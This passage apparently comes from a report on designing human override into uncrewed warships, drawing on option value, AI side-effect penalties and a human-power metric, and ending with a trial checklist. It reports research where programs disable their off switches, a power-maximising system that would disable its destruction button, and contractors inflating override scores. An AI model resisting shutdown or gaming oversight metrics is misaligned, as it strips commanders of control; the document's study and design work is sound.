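The uncrewed ship scores 10 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 14. The ship with berths scores 7 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 15.4, so the navy should pay for the berths.

A planner who assumes that the software will work compares 20 with 17 and buys the uncrewed ship. A more careful planner, who allows for failure, can still make the same mistake by deciding today how the ship with berths will sail in the second period. Sailing uncrewed would be worth 4 on average, and sailing with a crew would be worth 2 (assuming that a crew is worth the same whether or not the software works). The planner therefore plans to sail the ship uncrewed, values it at 7 + 4 = 11, and concludes that the berths are a waste of money. If the navy instead waits for the evidence before choosing,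 the second period is worth 8.4. The difference of 4.4 is the option value, which is more than the 3 that the berths cost.

The berths matter only if the software fails, in which case they raise the result from −20 to 2, a gain of 22. If p is the probability that the software is trustworthy, the berths are worth buying when 22 × (1 − p) is more than 3, that is, when p is below about 0.86. A navy that is 90 per cent sure of its software should therefore leave them out.

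### What the berths example takes for granted

The figure of −20 assumes that the navy cannot stop using a ship it no longer trusts. If it could retire the ship without further loss, the uncrewed ship would be worth 18 and would easily be the better choice. With the other numbers unchanged, the loss from a failure has to exceed 13 for the berths to be worthwhile. A loss that large is plausible if the ship does serious harm before anyone can stop it, or if the fleet has come to depend on ships like it, so the argument for berths is strongest when the navy is most locked in to using such ships.

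The example also assumes that a trained crew will be available. If the navy can find one only some of the time, and otherwise suffers the full loss, the berths are worth 4.4 multiplied by the chance of finding a crew. They cover their cost only if that chance is above 68 per cent. A navy that installs berths but lets its ship-handlers retire has wasted its money, and would have done better to buy the uncrewed ship openly.

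Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that in Arrow and Fisher's case, information arrives with time, whatever the owner does with the land. A navy, however, learns about a ship's software mostly by letting it sail the ship. If the navy buys berths and always fills them, it will learn little, so the argument supports having ships that can take a crew but sailing them without one most of the time.

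Even with learning, waiting is not always best. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the preference for flexibility holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when decision makers are very unwilling to trade benefits between periods. A navy that expects a war next year may be in that position. The uncrewed ship is the better choice if usefulness in the first period counts about one and a half times as much as later usefulness.

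Option value varies widely in practice. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, describes two studies. For tropical forests in Costa Rica, option value affected the decision much less than ordinary questions, such as how much the forests are worth to people in other countries. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, giving up the chance to wait and learn accounted for more than 75 per cent of the average amount people would pay. A navy would have to make its own estimate, and most of the work would be estimating how likely the software is to fail.

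### Measuring what a machine can still reach

Calculating option value requires a list of possible futures and a value for each. AI-safety researchers have looked for measures that need less foresight, based on how many things remain possible after a machine has acted.

One such measure is relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues use as their penalty. It needs a baseline, meaning a situation to compare with the present one. For every state the world could be in, the program works out how easily it could get there from the baseline and from where it is now. Each answer is a number from 0 (impossible) to 1 (already there). The penalty is the average loss:

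- penalty = average over all states x of max(reachability of x from the baseline − reachability of x from now, 0)

Suppose a ship could have reached any of four ports, but after a detour it has enough fuel to reach only two. If only the ports count and delay does not matter, the penalty is 2/4, or 0.5. An older measure checked only whether the machine could return to the baseline, so it penalised breaking one vase as much as breaking a hundred.

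The choice of baseline matters a lot. Krakovna and colleagues tested a robot in a simulated restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. When the baseline was the starting situation, the robot took the sushi off the belt, because eating it is irreversible. When the baseline was a world in which the robot had never acted, a different robot, rewarded for saving a vase from a conveyor belt, collected the reward and put the vase back to be smashed. The best baseline was the world as it would have been if the robot had skipped only its latest action. A force planner could make the same mistake as the restaurant robot if it compared a new fleet with today's, because it would penalise the new design for the loss of old ships that would have worn out anyway.

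Attainable utility preservation replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give a program its main task and a set of extra goals, and penalise any action that changes how well it could pursue the extra ones:

- adjusted reward = reward for the task − λ × (total change in the program's ability to achieve the extra goals, compared with doing nothing) ÷ (its total ability if it does nothing)

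The number λ sets how cautious the program is. Turner and colleagues chose the extra goals at random, and in small simulated worlds as few as five prevented damage. They explain this by arguing that an action that reduces the ability to achieve one goal tends to reduce the ability to achieve others. Wrecking a factory's machines, for example, makes it harder to produce almost anything, including whatever the owner turns out to want.

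The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses, which matters when the program has an off switch. A program that disables the switch can go on pursuing every goal and so has more ability than if it were shut down. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, with the never-acted baseline, programs penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while those penalised for any change did not.

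Penalising gains is not enough if the program looks only one step ahead. Turner and colleagues found that a program limited in this way still disabled its off switch, because the shutdown was a further step away and the immediate change was small. They recommend comparing the outcomes several steps later. Force planners have a similar problem over a longer period, since a two-week wargame ends long before a cut in training has any effect.

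These early tests used small grids, and the exact form of relative reachability requires comparing every possible state with every other. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) instead used SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. The program earned points for building or removing certain patterns, and the researchers measured how much it disturbed green patterns that did not affect its score.

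| Task | Side effects, as a share of those without the penalty | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Building in a quiet world | 28% | More |
| Removing patterns in a quiet world | About 75% | About the same |
| Building among more green patterns | 63% | Fewer |
| Building in a world with random growth | 39% | 11% more |

The penalty always helped, but by widely varying amounts. On two of the tasks, a crude penalty on every change to the grid prevented more damage, though the program earned fewer points. When the researchers raised λ far enough, the program stopped moving. A planner who penalised lost options too heavily might likewise end up buying nothing new.

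A more basic problem for override is that these measures count what the machine can do. A ship that can sail itself to any port retains all its options, even if no admiral can choose its destination.

### Measuring what people can still achieve

Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and the independent researcher Ram Potham have proposed a measure that counts people's options instead. They want AI systems to preserve and increase human power, which they define as the ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, calculate one person's power as follows:

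- power in bits = log2 of the sum, over all possible goals, of (chance of achieving the goal)²

The base-2 logarithm converts the sum into a number of yes-or-no choices, or bits. Someone who can reliably achieve any one of two goals has one bit of power, and someone who can reliably achieve any one of eight has three. The logarithm also lets separate powers be added, so an officer with one bit over a ship's course and two bits over its weapons has three in all.

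Squaring the chances rewards reliability. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) compares a person who can choose between two certain outcomes with a person who can choose between two coin tosses, which together have four possible outcomes. Without squaring, both people score 2 before the logarithm. With squaring, the first scores 2 and the second scores 4 × (1/2)² = 1. The paper's conditions for a sensible measure require an exponent above 1 but do not fix it at 2. Heitzig and Potham choose 2 partly because it makes the scale symmetrical. With k possible outcomes, full control scores plus log2(k) bits, and no influence over a purely random result scores minus log2(k) bits.

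For example, an admiral might want an uncrewed ship to continue, return home or go somewhere else. The ship continues unless someone intervenes, so the chance of achieving that goal is always 1. The chances of recalling and redirecting it depend on the link or the crew.

| Means of control | Chance of recall, and of redirection | Sum of squares | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 |
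| Link that works half the time | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.58 |
| Link that works nine times in ten | 0.9 | 2.62 | 1.39 |
| Reliable crew aboard | 1 | 3 | 1.58 |

Going from the poor link to the crew adds exactly one bit, the equivalent of a reliable yes-or-no choice. A good link provides most of that gain, so the measure does not inherently favour crews. But the planner has to use the probability that the link will work when the admiral needs it, which may be in a crisis while an enemy is jamming it. A link that works 99 per cent of the time in peace might belong in the second row.

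These figures treat the three goals as equally important and the only ones possible. They also leave out delay. The full formula reduces the value of a goal for every step it takes to reach, so a boarding team six hours away would score less than a crew on the bridge. Finally, the figures are based on the assumption that sailors always obey and never make mistakes, whereas Heitzig and Potham's method includes a model of how people really behave, including their errors. One result is that too many options can reduce a person's power. An officer who gets 300 battle plans and a few minutes to choose might score lower than one who gets ten.

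### Where the measure fits, and how far anyone has tested it

Heitzig and Potham mention that an AI system could treat human power as a constraint, for instance by never letting it fall below its starting level, though they warn that this may be impossible to satisfy. They concentrate on making human power the system's objective. A system with this objective would usually let people pause it, but in most of the cases they analyse, it would disable a button that destroys it, because pressing the button would permanently deprive people of the system's help.

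This is a strong reason to use the measure only during design. A planner can use it to compare ships without any ship having to optimise for it at sea. The people who approve the design can then require every armed ship to have a way to sink or disable it, whatever the formula gives.

So far the evidence for this measure is thin. The 2026 paper is theoretical, and the 2025 paper includes only one experiment, in which a locked door blocked a simulated person in a small grid. Although the program did not know where the person wanted to go, in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, open the door and move out of the way. Heitzig and Potham themselves call for independent researchers to try to break the approach.

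A related measure, called empowerment, tracks how strongly a person's actions influence what happens next. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) used an approximation of it to train a language model that helps programmers. The model learned to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer had a real decision to make. In a user study, the 18 participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78 per cent of the time and accepted its suggestions 31 per cent more often. Encouragingly, a measure like this can produce something people want to use. But programmers can delete suggestions they dislike, so the study provides little evidence about control over a machine that has stopped responding to commands.

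Giving one person more power can also take it from someone else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated an assistant that moved boxes around a grid to increase its user's empowerment while a bystander pursued their own goals. The bystander had less empowerment than with a neutral assistant in 27 to 96 per cent of the generated layouts, depending on the conditions. The assistant was not rewarded for harming the bystander, who did not count towards its score. Yang and colleagues add that reachability measures can miss this loss, because a place may remain reachable in principle even though the bystander's actions no longer determine who gets there.

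None of these experiments involved a ship, a fleet or a budget. For now, the human-power formula is most useful for making planners write down which goals people might have and how likely those people are to achieve each one, a list that could fit on one sheet of paper.

### Designing the team as well as the ship

The chances in the formula depend on people and procedures as much as on hardware. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, describe how to design all three together. They want human control to be a core objective in every phase of analysis, design and evaluation. They define meaningful human control as people making all the moral decisions, with enough time and information to do so, and machines at most carrying them out.

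That boundary is hard to draw. A guided torpedo carries out a decision that someone made before launching it. A mine that explodes when it recognises a certain type of ship by its sound leaves more of the decision to the machine, and an uncrewed vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat leaves even more. Van Diggelen and colleagues think only expert judgement can settle where the machine starts to decide.

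They also separate prior control, which people exercise before a problem arises, from realtime control, which they exercise during it. Officers planning a mission have time to think but can only guess at the circumstances, while an operator watching events knows the circumstances but may have seconds to act. Good designs use both, settling as much as possible beforehand and leaving room for late changes. Force design is an extreme form of prior control, because planners may be working thirty years before the decision that their ship makes possible or impossible. They know so little about that decision that they should leave more room for late changes than a mission planner would.

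The method starts by giving the people concerned a realistic task that poses a moral problem, to find out what they care about and when they need to step in. Designers then divide the work between people and machines, evaluate the result and repeat the process. They must avoid giving a person a job that nobody could do, such as taking over a car in the middle of an emergency, because that person will get the blame without having had control. Van Diggelen and colleagues applied some of the methods with military users to a search-and-rescue task involving soldiers and robots. This is a reasonable start, but the task is much easier than commanding an armed ship through jamming.

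Software suppliers can also limit human control. In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) want people to be able to reject a model's output and trace its origin. Difficult cases would go to someone more senior, and no output could trigger an attack by itself. They also propose asking whether a mission could continue if a supplier changed its policy or withdrew. They argue for an architecture whose inner workings they keep secret, and they report no trial. Their question is still a good one, and a navy could ask the same about recalling a ship. If the ship can interpret a recall order only through one company's model, the company can remove that ability with an update.

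### Meeting the standard on paper

Any score for override capacity gives contractors a reason to raise the score without improving the ship, and the formula for human power makes this easy. In the example above, a contractor could replace "go somewhere else" with ten destinations, bringing the list to twelve goals. A ship whose link works half the time would then score log2(3.75), or about 1.9 bits. That is higher than the crewed ship's 1.58 bits on the original list, even though the link is no more reliable than before.

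Heitzig and Potham expect such problems and warn of "wishful thinking" in the model of the world that the calculation relies on. They would have their system favour high-scoring actions without always taking the highest. A planner can do something similar by examining why each of the ten best designs did well. It also helps if one official writes the list of goals for every bidder.

A physical trial, with faults the contractor does not know about in advance, is better protection. Contractors can still prepare for the trial instead of for operations at sea, but a crew that can recover a ship from a fault it has never seen probably has most of the skill the navy wanted.

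### Who else could use the override

An enemy could also enter through a hatch or steal a recall signal. Within a navy, an officer with bad intentions could use the same controls to take a ship from its lawful commander.

The navy can reduce these dangers by limiting what the override does. A boarding team needs a control unit that can stop the ship, turn it round or lock its weapons, but not one that can fire them. An enemy who seized the unit could then send the ship home or leave it drifting, which would be bad but much less harmful than firing its missiles at the navy. Requiring two people to authorise a takeover makes theft harder still, but takes more staff and time.

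The danger from inside is harder to address because it depends on whose power the planner counts. A central control that lets one admiral take over thirty ships would raise that admiral's score and lower the score of every officer who could have refused an illegal order. Heitzig and Potham's formula for groups limits such trades. At the setting they chose in 2025, no gain for one person can offset the loss of another's last yes-or-no choice. But if applied to everyone, the formula would also count the power of the enemy, which a warship exists to reduce. Officials would have to decide whom to include, and they should name those people's posts in the requirement.

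### The price in combat power

Override capacity usually reduces combat power. In the berths example, it removes 3 of the 10 points of usefulness in the first period. Sailors may die if their navy has too few ships, and its later flexibility will not help them.

A navy does not have to buy the same override for every ship, though. Suppose it wants ten ships that share the same steering software, which either works on all of them or fails on all of them. Using the earlier numbers, ten uncrewed ships are worth 200 if the software works and −100 if it fails. Five uncrewed ships and five with berths are worth 185 or −5, so the navy gives up 15 points in the good case to avoid nearly all of the loss in the bad one. Ten ships with berths do better still in the bad case, at 90, but are worth only 170 in the good one. Fitting a ship with a hatch and a control unit but no bunks would cost less than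 including the bunks, and could still be enough to bring the ship home.

Some ships should go without human override. A small, unarmed drone that runs out of fuel in an hour, for example, will stop by itself before any boarding team arrives.

### A rival who does not pay

Van Diggelen and colleagues acknowledge that an enemy may ignore the standards a navy sets itself, and that a badly defined ban could leave the side that obeys it dangerously weak. A rival that builds ships without bridges or bunks can spend the money it saves on more missiles.

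This argument is strongest against checks that slow down fighting, such as requiring an officer to approve each shot at an incoming missile. It has less force against the ability to recall a ship, which costs money but need not delay any shots. Recall also benefits the navy that pays for it, whatever its rival has built, because a ship that continues its mission after a ceasefire may pull its own government back into the war.

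The rival's extra missiles could still decide a long war. An agreement that both sides keep their armed ships recallable would help, but it would be difficult to check. Inspectors can see whether a ship has a hatch, but they would have much more trouble finding out whether anyone has practised using it.

### A checklist with tests that a ship can fail

Planners can turn the five parts of override capacity into requirements, each with a trial. The limits in the table are examples for an armed ship that normally sails without a crew, and a navy would set its own. Someone independent of both the builder and the command that ordered the ship should choose the day and run the trials. A failed trial should delay the next order. The navy should repeat the trials of skill and staffing every year, because people leave and forget.

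| Part | What the planner asks for | Trial | The ship or the navy fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | A way aboard and controls that work without the data link or the supplier's help | With the link off and the ship moving in rough water, a team boards it and turns it round | The team cannot board, or the ship has not turned 30 minutes after they do |
| Skill | Sailors who can find out what is wrong as well as steer | Examiners pick a team from the roster without warning and give it a false position reading and one hidden fault | The team misses either of them, or takes a course that would run the ship aground |
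| Staff | Enough teams for all the ships that an enemy could cut off at once | The navy cuts the links to a whole squadron on an ordinary weekday | Any armed ship has no team that is free, trained and within range |
| Information | A reliable estimate of where a silent ship is and what it will do next | After 24 hours of silence, officers write down the ship's position and its next action | The ship is outside the area they marked, or does something else |
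| Time | A takeover that is faster than the harm it should prevent | A clock runs from the order to recall the ship until the ship turns for home | The recall takes longer than the ship would need to reach the place where it could start a fight |
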